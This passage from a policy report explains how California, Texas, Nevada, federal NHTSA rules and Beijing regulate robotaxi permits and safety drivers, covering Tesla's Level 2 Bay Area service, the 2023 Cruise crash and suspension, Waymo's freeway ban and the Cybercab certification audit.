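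From that day, Waymo could charge for driverless rides throughout the new area and in the Ojai vehicle. The DMV can still restrict what it has approved, and it has since barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

### The legal status of Tesla's Bay Area cars

Tesla's Bay Area service runs on a charter-party permit alone. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*, an AI-generated article published by 洗车日 (2026), puts Tesla in the same licensing category as limousine companies. This is consistent with the CPUC's official list, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, which does not include Tesla, though the list is old enough to include Cruise.

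The arrangement is legal because California defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, at Level 3 or above. Tesla labels its Bay Area car Level 2, so it is legally an ordinary car with driver assistance, and the employee is an ordinary chauffeur. Tesla cannot remove the employee, who is the car's only legal driver.

Because Tesla's Bay Area service is outside the autonomous vehicle programmes, the DMV's training rules for safety drivers don't apply to its drivers, although supervising software that seldom fails is just as hard in a Level 2 car. The CPUC's limits on driverless cars at airports don't apply either. According to 洗车日, Tesla obtained permission to serve San José's airport in October 2025, when companies in the driverless pilot could not carry passengers to any airport.

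Tesla also avoids filing the CPUC's data reports, so the commission gets none of this data from the company's largest service area. Companies in the four programmes report quarterly, and in November 2024 the commission adopted new reporting requirements for both pilots and deployments. When it created the deployment programmes in 2020, it planned to use such data to revise its rules.

Accounts of Tesla's permits differ, partly because people confuse the two agencies. The headline of the 洗车日 article, that Tesla is not on California's list of autonomous driving permits, is correct for the CPUC's programmes but wrong for the DMV's. Tesla already held a DMV permit to test with a safety driver in March 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), and Tesla Robotaxi LLC held one in October 2026. On 5 November 2026, Tesla had neither a driverless testing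 permit nor a deployment permit. It may have applied for either, because the DMV lists only the permits it has granted, not the applications it has received.

Tesla's paid rides do not count toward the next permit, because the first 50,000 miles have to be autonomous miles under the testing permit, and a company cannot charge for rides in a test vehicle. Fifty test cars each driving 100 miles a day could cover that distance in only ten days. After that, Tesla would need the driverless testing permit, another 50,000 miles, a deployment permit and a vote by the CPUC's commissioners, which took eight months in Waymo's case.

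Tesla's description of its system as Level 2 may not settle the question permanently. Under the April rules, a car can count as autonomous if its maker designed it with the goal of operating at Level 3 or above, and the DMV may consider demonstrations, reports by other regulators and news coverage when deciding. A car can still be a test vehicle when someone is monitoring it. Tesla already carries passengers in Texas and Florida with nobody from the company aboard. If its Bay Area cars run much the same software, the DMV would have good reason to ask whether they are really Level 2. Tesla could reply that the version it offers in California relies on the driver, and that would be a serious argument under the SAE standard.

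### What the CPUC has decided about Level 2 services

The CPUC has not decided what to do about paid services that use Level 2 cars. In August 2025 it opened a rulemaking whose scope includes driver-assistance systems in passenger transport (CPUC, 2025). In that proceeding, Waymo proposed that riders consent before each Level 2 trip, and Tesla objected.

On 4 September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a first set of rules in the CPUC's draft *Track 1A Decision* (2026). The draft would let companies in the driverless pilot serve airports for the first time and require more operators to publish where, when and in what weather their cars may drive. It also covers new vehicle types and the reinstatement of suspended permits, but not Level 2 systems. The rulemaking would remain open.

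A proposed decision has no legal force until the commissioners vote for it, and the earliest they could do that is 8 October. The evidence that they have adopted it is weak. 洗车日 describes a December resolution under which a company with the right autonomous permit and the airport's consent need only notify the CPUC by email. The September draft is stricter, requiring a driverless service to wait for written approval from staff. The commissioners may have relaxed the text before adopting it, or the article may be wrong. Either version would have little effect on Tesla's present service, because that service isn't in any of the programmes the draft covers.

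### Two explanations for the drivers

Under its current permits, Tesla must keep a driver in every Bay Area car. It is harder to explain why Tesla has not obtained the other permits.

Tesla may not yet trust its software in the Bay Area. To test without a driver, it would have to certify to the DMV that the system can operate with nobody at the wheel, describe its safety case and submit a year of failure records. A company with doubts about how its cars handle San Francisco would delay applying. Tesla's description of the service as Level 2 fits this explanation, as does its record in Austin, where it kept monitors aboard for months before it began removing them. The explanation fits less well with Tesla's current operations in eight Texas and Florida cities, where it has no on-board staff. Either the Bay Area is harder for the software, or Tesla is less sure of meeting California's requirements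 than its own.

The other explanation is that Tesla wants to avoid the reporting that comes with the autonomous vehicle programmes. It told the CPUC that operational design domains contain trade secrets and that companies should not have to publish them. It also opposed new data reports on airport trips and publishing airport permissions. These objections alone are weak evidence of a motive, because Waymo and Zoox also opposed new disclosure of their domains and new airport data, yet take part in the programmes. Better evidence is that Tesla, unlike its competitors, had blacked out the descriptions in all its federal crash reports.

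Tesla has a further reason to keep the Level 2 label, because it would have to stop charging for rides in its Bay Area cars if it reclassified them as autonomous today. But fares don't explain why Tesla hasn't moved on to driverless testing, since it could keep selling Level 2 rides while testing other cars under its DMV permit. Running similar software under both labels might, however, lead the DMV to question the Level 2 label.

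The number of autonomous miles Tesla drives under its testing permit would be a useful clue to its plans. Regular testing across the Bay Area would suggest that Tesla means to remove the drivers and is still working on the software. If Tesla did not use the permit, it would probably not be busy validating the system for California, but that would not show whether it was deterred by the reporting requirements or had more profitable places to expand.

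## When permission is withdrawn and human drivers return

In October 2023, Cruise lost its driverless permits in a day but kept its permit to test the same cars with a safety driver. In November 2026, California's DMV restricted Waymo more narrowly. The company may still send out cars with nobody aboard on city streets, but it needs a person at the wheel on freeways.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

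At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, with her still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). She was seriously injured.

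Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the software had correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and that the Nissan had caused the first impact by launching her into the Cruise car's path. The software caused the second movement by misclassifying the impact as a side collision and pulling the car over, when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software failed to identify the car as already being in the outermost lane.

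The car might have gone farther, since Cruise had programmed it to move as much as 100 feet, according to the blogger Dan Luu's detailed notes on the investigation. It stopped early because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software misclassified as a failed sensor.

After a minor side collision, pulling over may well be the safest choice. But a safety driver who had just seen a person go under the car would almost certainly have kept it still. Cruise's remote staff could not do this because the car moved before they connected to it.

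### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise safety manager wrote in an internal chat that the car had driven another one or two car lengths. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise staff met NHTSA at 10:30 a.m. and the DMV and highway patrol an hour later, and did not mention the dragging at either meeting. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and answer any questions.

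The DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, concluded that staff played or tried to play the whole video, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so its report is weak evidence of what the officials saw. Still, the video played properly that afternoon for San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, whose officials noticed the dragging and asked about it. In both accounts, Cruise never mentioned the dragging to the DMV at the meeting.

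Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA's form required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of both the report it filed on 3 October and the ten-day report. According to Luu, a paralegal filed the ten-day report, and nobody had told the paralegal to add the missing facts.

Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, so it probably did not plan a lasting concealment. Quinn Emanuel also found no proof that staff meant to mislead anyone in the oral briefings. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that its written report to NHTSA was a false record intended to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

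### Why the DMV suspended Cruise

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for deployment and one for testing. In suspending the deployment permit, it found that the cars were not safe for public operation, because the pullover suggested that they might not respond properly when a crash involved a pedestrian. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the pullover. The car in the crash had been running under the deployment permit, but the California DMV (2023) reasoned in a companion order that Cruise's driverless test cars might behave the same way.

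Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff. That explanation gives too little weight to the DMV's first finding. The DMV learned of the second movement and of Cruise's silence at the same time, so the timing can't show whether either failure alone would have been enough. On 3 October, when the DMV knew only about the first impact, it had left the permits in place.

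The DMV set no end date for the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) notes that Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. Cruise went further than the DMV required and stopped all its driving nationwide, including cars with safety drivers and cars driven manually. It recalled 950 systems to change the software. The chief executive left, and nine others, including senior managers, followed in December.

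The fines were small compared with the loss of the service. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving details out of its reports, according to the radio station KSFO, and the criminal case cost another $500,000. Under a three-year agreement with prosecutors, Cruise also had to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500.

When Cruise returned to public roads in Phoenix in the spring of 2024, people drove the cars by hand at first. Cruise then switched the software back on with safety drivers watching it, and in the autumn it brought cars back to two cities south of San Francisco, again with people at the wheel. It never resumed its driverless service. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It did not give the suspension as a reason, although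 a year without a driverless service can only have made it harder for Cruise to compete.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026, after several cars drove into stretches closed for construction. In June it filed a recall report with NHTSA describing more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Some of the cars had driven past signs showing that a ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Freeway rides were gradually returning by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

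The changes Waymo made over the summer did not solve the problem. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

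On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It called the freeway operation an imminent hazard to public safety because the cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but the DMV acted on the danger to the workers. A good crash record elsewhere would have provided little evidence about that danger.

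The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls with NHTSA. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

One recall covers the closed freeway lanes. Waymo is still working on a permanent fix and is keeping its cars off freeways until then. The other covers intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software for this second problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic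 Control* (2026)).

To lift the restriction, Waymo has to show the DMV that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has given no timetable. It has reason to ask for more than a description of new software, since the corrective measures taken after May did not work. NHTSA has a similar doubt about a different Waymo fix, a late-2025 update meant to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. It began examining the update in November because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it.

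Waymo still drives on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. These tests do not replace the passenger rides it withdrew. Passengers still get a car with an empty driver's seat, but it takes city streets. Freeway rides had not resumed by 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), and Waymo had no date for bringing them back.

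### How far each restriction reached

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the DMV did | Suspended the deployment and driverless testing permits | Added a freeway restriction to both permits |
| Driverless operation still allowed in California | None | City streets |
| Driving with a safety driver | Allowed, but Cruise stopped it for months | Allowed, and Waymo tests on freeways this way |
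| What the company stopped elsewhere | All driving | Driverless freeway rides |
| Injuries in the incidents behind the action | One pedestrian, seriously hurt | None reported |
| Did the DMV allege misrepresentation? | Yes | Not among its stated reasons |

The kind of failure explains much of the difference. Waymo's cars made errors in freeway closures and around a police traffic break, so the DMV could remove most of that danger by excluding freeways. Cruise's error concerned what a car does after hitting someone, which can happen on any street. The DMV also relies on companies for most of what it knows about their cars, so once it believed that Cruise had misled it, it had less reason to trust Cruise's assurances about the rest of its operation.

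The DMV may also have become more willing to use partial measures. The Sierra Daily News reports that under the state's 2026 rules, companies whose cars enter an area closed by emergency officials can face permit restrictions as well as suspension. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially since only one involved an injury.

### Does fear of a ban keep monitors in the cars?

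*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) uses Cruise as an example of how quickly one safety incident can derail a robotaxi business. Cruise lost its permits after the October crash, even though the crash involved its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. On an earnings call in October 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said Tesla was moving slowly because even one accident would make headlines around the world.

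A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Let p be the chance per mile of a crash that shuts the service down, L the cost of the shutdown, and c the share of such crashes that an employee in the car would prevent. The employee is worth keeping, on this ground alone, as long as

c × p × L > the cost of the employee per mile

Suppose p is one in five million, as in Cruise's case, c is one half and L is $1 billion. The monitor then saves an expected $100 per mile and, at $45 an hour and an average of 15 mph, costs $3 per mile. The saving would equal the cost only if such crashes happened about once every 167 million miles. The inputs are guesses, and Cruise's rate comes from a single crash, but the gap is large enough that a cautious company could reasonably keep its monitors for a long time.

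The calculation leaves out what a company gives up by keeping an employee in every car, including most of the reason for building a robotaxi. It also assumes that a shutdown follows only from crashes the employee fails to prevent, but Cruise could have avoided one of the DMV's two findings by describing the dragging at the meeting. A safety driver is not complete protection either. Uber had one in the car in Tempe and still did not resume testing until nine months after the crash.

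Companies have not always acted as if they feared a ban. The day after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff raised the question of grounding the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. Waymo had lost freeway access once in 2026 and still returned without drivers. When it lost access again, it withdrew the freeway rides and kept the city service driverless. A company can respond to the risk of a ban by operating in fewer places, which costs far less than hiring thousands of safety drivers.

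A company may also say it is being careful when its software isn't ready, because investors will forgive caution more readily than slow progress. Musk's forecast gives this suspicion some support. On the same October call, he expected Tesla to have no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of 2025, but the first rides without a monitor came in January 2026, and the wider removal took months longer. The delay could mean that Tesla was being careful or that the software needed more work.

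The calculation suggests that these explanations overlap. Fear of a shutdown matters most to a company that doesn't know how often its software would cause a serious crash, or knows it would happen too often. Better software lowers p, and better evidence lets the company rely on a low estimate of p. If Tesla published its monitors' near misses, outsiders could better judge whether it keeps monitors out of caution or because its software is weak.

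Tesla has no driverless permit in California, so fear of losing one cannot explain why its Bay Area cars have drivers. A serious crash there could still hurt a later permit application or damage Tesla's driverless business in Texas and Florida.

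## Texas, Nevada and the federal vehicle standards

Texas issued no permits for driverless taxis when Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, so Tesla had no permit to wait for or lose. Tesla still put safety monitors in its cars, although Waymo was already carrying passengers around the city with nobody from the company aboard.

### Texas law when Tesla launched

The law in force that summer was the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, which took effect in September 2017. The Act allowed automated vehicles to drive themselves on Texas roads, including commercially, with or without a human operator inside. It required each vehicle to be capable of obeying traffic law, to have a recording device, insurance and registration, and to comply with federal standards, but it set up no procedure for checking any of this before launch. It also barred state agencies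 and cities from adding their own rules, and the Senate Research Center, which analyses bills for the Texas Senate, noted that it gave no agency new rulemaking power.

The monitors were therefore Tesla's choice, and they did not strengthen its legal position. The Act covered only software capable of driving "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator". If Tesla's cars needed the monitor to drive safely, they fell outside the Act and needed a licensed driver like any other car. If Electrek was right that the Austin cars ran supervised software, the service was illegal.

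A lawyer for Tesla could have argued that the Act defined a human operator as someone who controls the entire driving task, which a person with a stop button does not do. But under that reading, software of any quality would have qualified as long as its supervisor had no steering wheel. No Texas official was responsible for deciding whether this reading was correct. Tesla may well have needed the monitors for safety, but the law left that decision to the company.

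### What a company now certifies

A few weeks before Tesla's launch, the Texas Legislature passed a replacement, *S.B. No. 2807*. Companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the last of the state's new rules took effect. Since that date, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (Texas DMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially "without a human driver". Operating without authorisation is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

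The applicant gives its contact details and the identification number, year, make and model of every vehicle. It then states that each vehicle

- is capable of obeying Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law, including the federal safety standards;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if that system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
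- carries the required insurance.

The applicant also certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan has to explain how to reach a fleet specialist, how to move the car off the road and how to tell whether the car is driving itself.

The Texas DMV "shall approve" a complete application for authorisation. Texas law sets no minimum mileage and requires no driving test or safety case, whereas California requires 100,000 test miles and a description of the safety case. The Texas authorisation is free and never expires, according to the DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

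In *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the Texas DMV answered nine sets of comments on its draft rules. One member of the public wanted automated cars to pass a driving test, Dallas wanted companies to submit their crash history, and Austin wanted them to disclose the SAE level of their systems and report when they removed the driver's controls from a car. The department replied each time that it had no authority to require these measures.

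Tesla had its authorisation on the first day of enforcement. EVMagz, a small trade site, reported that state records for 28 May listed Tesla Robotaxi LLC with 42 vehicles, all apparently Model Ys. The state had been taking applications since 21 April, as the Texas DMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) announced, so the timing was not a sign of special treatment. Companies add cars to an existing authorisation through an online account. Tesla could therefore expand from 42 cars to 1,958 by early December without having to show the state how the first 42 had driven.

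Texas law defines an automated motor vehicle as one that can operate at Level 4 or 5, so by registering its Model Ys as such, Tesla in effect declared them capable of Level 4. That seems inconsistent with the Level 2 label on its Bay Area cars, and California's DMV could easily check the Texas register if it questioned the label.

### Whether a monitor is a "human driver"

Texas's authorisation requirement covers only rides without a human driver. If a monitor in the passenger seat counts as a human driver, a company can run a monitored service in the state without authorisation.

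The 2017 Act defined a human operator as someone controlling the "entire" driving task. Senate Bill 2807 replaced this with a human driver, a person in the vehicle who "controls all or part of" the task. The new law lists braking, responding to events, and monitoring the vehicle and the roadway among the parts of the task. A monitor with a finger on a stop button watches the road and can brake the car, which is part of the task.

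The law makes the engaged system the vehicle's operator and defines it as performing the whole driving task, so one could object that the monitor controls nothing while the software is driving.

This argument proves too much, because it would also mean that a safety driver with both hands next to the wheel is not a human driver, and that every ride with the software switched on counts as a ride without one. The law also allows a car to run with its system engaged "regardless of whether a human driver is physically present", which makes sense only if a human driver can be present while the system drives. The word "controls" therefore has to cover someone whose job is to step in and who has the means to do it.

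It is less clear how much control the person needs. A passenger can also stop the car by tapping a button that makes it pull over, but nobody would call that passenger the driver. A monitor is different because their job is to watch the road and their stop button acts more directly. Based on the text alone, a monitor is probably a human driver, but a court could reasonably decide that a stop button gives too little control.

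The legislative history doesn't help much. In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor's statement of purpose concerns trucking companies that want to install safety equipment without turning their contractors into employees. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a related bill describes the change from "entire" to "all or part" without giving a reason.

Austin asked the Texas DMV to clarify whether a remotely driven car counts as having no human driver. The department answered that a remote operator does not meet the definition of a human driver because that person is not in the vehicle.

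| Company's person | A "human driver" in Texas? | Authorisation needed for paid rides? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver at the wheel | Almost certainly | No |
| Monitor in the passenger seat with a stop button | Probably, but no ruling | Probably not |
| Employee riding along with no controls and no duty to watch | No | Yes |
| Remote driver who can steer and brake | No, according to the Texas DMV | Yes |
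| Nobody | No | Yes |

So a company may avoid the paperwork by using someone who can only stop the car, but not by using a remote driver who can steer it. The table also implies that the state's register may leave out the services with the least proven software, because those services still carry staff.

This makes little practical difference, because the form is free and requires no evidence of good driving, so a company in doubt can apply. Tesla did, and from 28 May it could carry passengers in its registered cars with or without a monitor, so Texas law gave it no reason to keep or remove the monitors that remained.

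### When a Texas robotaxi turns out to be unsafe

The Texas DMV can suspend or restrict an authorisation if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public. By law, the vehicle's operation must have caused serious bodily injury or be likely to cause it. The department says on its programme page that it is unlikely to act on anything less.

Even then, the department must first send the company a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company certifies that it has done so and explains how, the matter can end there. Otherwise, the department issues a decision, and the company has ten days to request a review, which the department must finish within another ten. The sanction takes effect only after that. The company can then demand a hearing before a separate state office, and if none takes place within 60 days of the final decision,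 the company automatically regains its authorisation.

The Texas DMV can act more quickly over missing paperwork. It may suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to update its documents, and it normally allows five days to answer a request for a current one. When Dallas asked for a way to halt unsafe operators quickly, the department pointed to this power and wrote that it could request documents when it suspected a safety problem. This is a poor substitute because the department must lift the suspension promptly once it receives the documents, so a company that files quickly would face little disruption even if its cars were dangerous.

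The Texas DMV could not have restricted Waymo's freeway driving within days, as California's DMV did in November. It would have had to let Waymo keep operating while the company corrected the fault.

Fear of losing a permit is therefore a weak explanation for why Tesla kept safety monitors in its Austin robotaxis. Tesla had no Texas permit to lose in June 2025, and since May 2026 it has held one that the state can withdraw only slowly. Tesla could still have worried about lawsuits, bad publicity, a federal recall or new legislation.

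### Nevada, Florida and New York

Nevada requires more of robotaxi companies than Texas does before their first ride. When Nevada's transport regulator approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari on 20 August 2026, it capped their fleets for the first 12 months at 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for the other two. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's announcement did not explain the difference, and Tesla's higher cap does not show that the regulator considered its cars safer.

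After Nevada approves a company, the regulator's staff must verify that it meets the conditions before they issue a permit. The conditions include vehicle inspection documents, insurance, fares filed in advance and details of the customer app. The company must then start service within 120 days. It needs new approval to change its operational design domain or service area, whereas a company in Texas can change either without approval. Tesla had not started service in Las Vegas by early December.

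Florida's law is closer to Texas's. Since July 2019 it has allowed a fully autonomous vehicle to operate with no human operator aboard, and Tesla's cars in Miami, Orlando and Tampa run without staff in them.

New York state law, by contrast, still required a licensed person in the car when Waymo received a permit to test in New York City in August 2025. Under such a rule, a company has to keep its safety driver however good its software becomes.

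### What federal law decides

Federal law regulates how cars are built and leaves the states to decide who may drive. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. Under a system known as self-certification, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the standards, and no federal agency approves a design before it goes on sale. NHTSA investigates if it has doubts.

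The federal vehicle standards don't set a required level of skill for driving software. NHTSA has begun to develop what it calls the first such standards in the world, but they are at an early stage. A month before Tesla's Austin launch, Mishra quoted Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, as saying that it could force a recall but could not "require some sort of pre-approval before Tesla can launch".

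The federal vehicle standards have little effect on whether an employee rides in a robotaxi based on an ordinary car. A Tesla Model Y has a steering wheel and a brake pedal, so it meets the equipment standards whether or not anyone is in the driver's seat. Federal law neither required Tesla's monitors nor delayed their removal.

The rules do matter for vehicles without manual controls, such as Zoox's robotaxi and the Cybercab, because these cannot carry a safety driver. An employee could ride in one with a stop button, but if the software proved unreliable on some type of road, the company could not put a person at the wheel and keep operating, as Waymo has done in its freeway tests. California also requires somebody in the driver's seat for the first 50,000 test miles, so a company would have to drive them in another model or fit temporary controls. Tesla cannot add Cybercabs to its present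 Bay Area service, because a Level 2 car needs a driver who can take over.

### Zoox's two attempts

A manufacturer whose vehicle doesn't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. The law caps such an exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year, a serious limit for a company hoping to mass-produce robotaxis.

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption, certifying in 2022 that its vehicle complied with the existing rules. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the two were in a standoff for about two years until Zoox changed course, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

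In August 2025, NHTSA let Zoox use its vehicles on public roads for research and demonstrations, according to Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025). A second exemption, which made fares possible, runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to the Federal Register (2026). It covers up to 5,000 vehicles over the two years. Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105 at the time, far below the cap, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

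An exemption is the closest thing in federal law to advance approval of a robotaxi. Zoox had to describe how it would operate, and NHTSA's letter on the demonstration exemption includes Zoox's statement that remote assistants would monitor the service. Smart Cities Dive reported that the commercial exemption comes with "enhanced oversight" and that Zoox still had to meet Nevada's and California's requirements before it could charge for rides. A company that certifies its own vehicle doesn't have to tell NHTSA how it will operate before launch.

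### The Cybercab audit

Tesla has taken the route that Zoox abandoned. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that they met all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the data behind Tesla's certification, including how far it relied on Tesla's judgment that some standards don't apply to the car.

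A week later NHTSA followed up with a legal order containing 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reported that Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully. Those penalties would not be for the design itself.

One NHTSA request concerns the braking standard, under which the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", which the Cybercab lacks. NHTSA also asked about mirrors, the requirement that turn signals cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them afterwards might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

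Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. The argument has some merit, since pedals are useless without a driver. Axios thought the Zoox ruling should encourage Tesla, because NHTSA acknowledged in it that its authority over autonomous vehicles is limited.

That encouragement seems misplaced. NHTSA has little authority over how well software drives, but it clearly has authority over brake pedals. It is also working on eight changes to the standards, including those on pedals and mirrors, and said when it opened the audit that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. If those standards already did not apply to cars like the Cybercab, much of that work and Zoox's exemption would be unnecessary.

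The federal rule may still change in Tesla's favor. The Next Web reported in September that NHTSA had proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles designed only for automated driving, and that it expected the change later in the year. If that happens, any violation by Tesla would have occurred shortly before the requirement ended.

The audit has produced no public result. Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, got about four, and answered by the new deadline of 30 October. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of the reply was a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla made the expected argument.

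The outcome matters more for Tesla's plans than for its current fleet. Tesla has registered fewer than 2,000 Cybercabs in Texas, which would fit under an exemption for 2,500. But Nevada alone has approved up to 5,000 Teslas in a year, and with an exemption at most half could be Cybercabs. The rest would need steering wheels. A finding against Tesla could also cause problems for the company in Texas, where it has stated that its automated driving system complies with the federal standards.

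### Checks after launch

Because so little approval is required beforehand, regulators depend on what they learn once the cars are carrying passengers. Nevada's permits require crash reports in addition to those companies must already file with NHTSA. The Texas DMV cannot require applicants to provide a crash history, so it relies on complaints, police and any federal records it chooses to look up. It has accepted public complaints online since late May, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

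Crash reports miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody, but NHTSA can also act on complaints, and anyone may petition it to investigate a defect. On 23 September 2026 it received a petition, supported by three links to videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) shows that the agency opened a file on 9 October covering an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs, with no crashes or injuries on record.

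NHTSA is still deciding whether to grant the petition, although the headline of Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls this a probe. Three videos can show that a car sped, but not how often the fleet does. The federal inquiry into Waymo and school buses is further along and covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

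Texas police can ticket speeding in school zones without waiting for NHTSA to decide the school-zone issue, because it is an ordinary traffic offence. When a car is driving itself under a state authorisation, the company that holds the authorisation gets the ticket.

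## How China, Britain and Abu Dhabi stage the removal of the safety operator

A robotaxi company in Texas decides when its employee leaves the car, but in Beijing city officials made that decision, and for a year they also decided which seat the employee sat in. The officials call this person a safety operator or safety supervisor, terms that cover both safety drivers and safety monitors.

### Beijing's three permits

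Chinese cities issue their own robotaxi permits, as Deng and He (2026) explain in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*. In Beijing, the office that runs an automated-driving demonstration zone granted permits to Baidu, the internet company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, and Pony.ai, a developer of self-driving cars. Both had to start with an employee in the driver's seat.

| Permit | Where the employee had to be | Cars |
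|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Front passenger seat | 14 in all |
| November 2022 | Back seat | Up to 10 per company |
| April 2023 | Outside the car, supervising remotely | 10 per company |

Fan (2022) reported the first of these permits, China Daily reported the second, and Beijing E-Town (2023), the district's own news service, reported the third. Each permit covered 60 square kilometres of Yizhuang, a southern suburb. Beijing therefore moved the employee while keeping the area the same size and the fleet small. If crashes had become more common after a move, officials would have had good reason to suspect the employee's absence rather than harder roads.

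In the November stage, the employee sat in the back seat and could not reach the wheel or pedals, so the service was close to driverless. The employee could still observe what the car did, look after passengers and drive the car away once it had stopped.

If the software stays the same when employees lose the means to intervene, any rise in crashes could in principle show how many they had been preventing, which a monitored fleet's crash record doesn't show. Beijing's fleets were too small to measure such a rise. Twenty cars driving 120 miles a day would have covered about 360,000 miles in the five months between the second and third permits, less than human drivers average between police-recorded crashes.

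According to Thai PBS World's *China green-lights self-driving passenger vehicles in Beijing*, Kong Lei, the director of the zone's office, said the requirements for leaving the driver's seat empty covered test mileage with staff aboard, the number of orders, user feedback and use of the app. Outsiders cannot tell how strict these requirements were without the figures for each. Only test mileage has much to do with safety. User feedback can miss dangerous driving, since a passenger looking at a phone may not notice a near miss with a cyclist and may still rate the ride highly.

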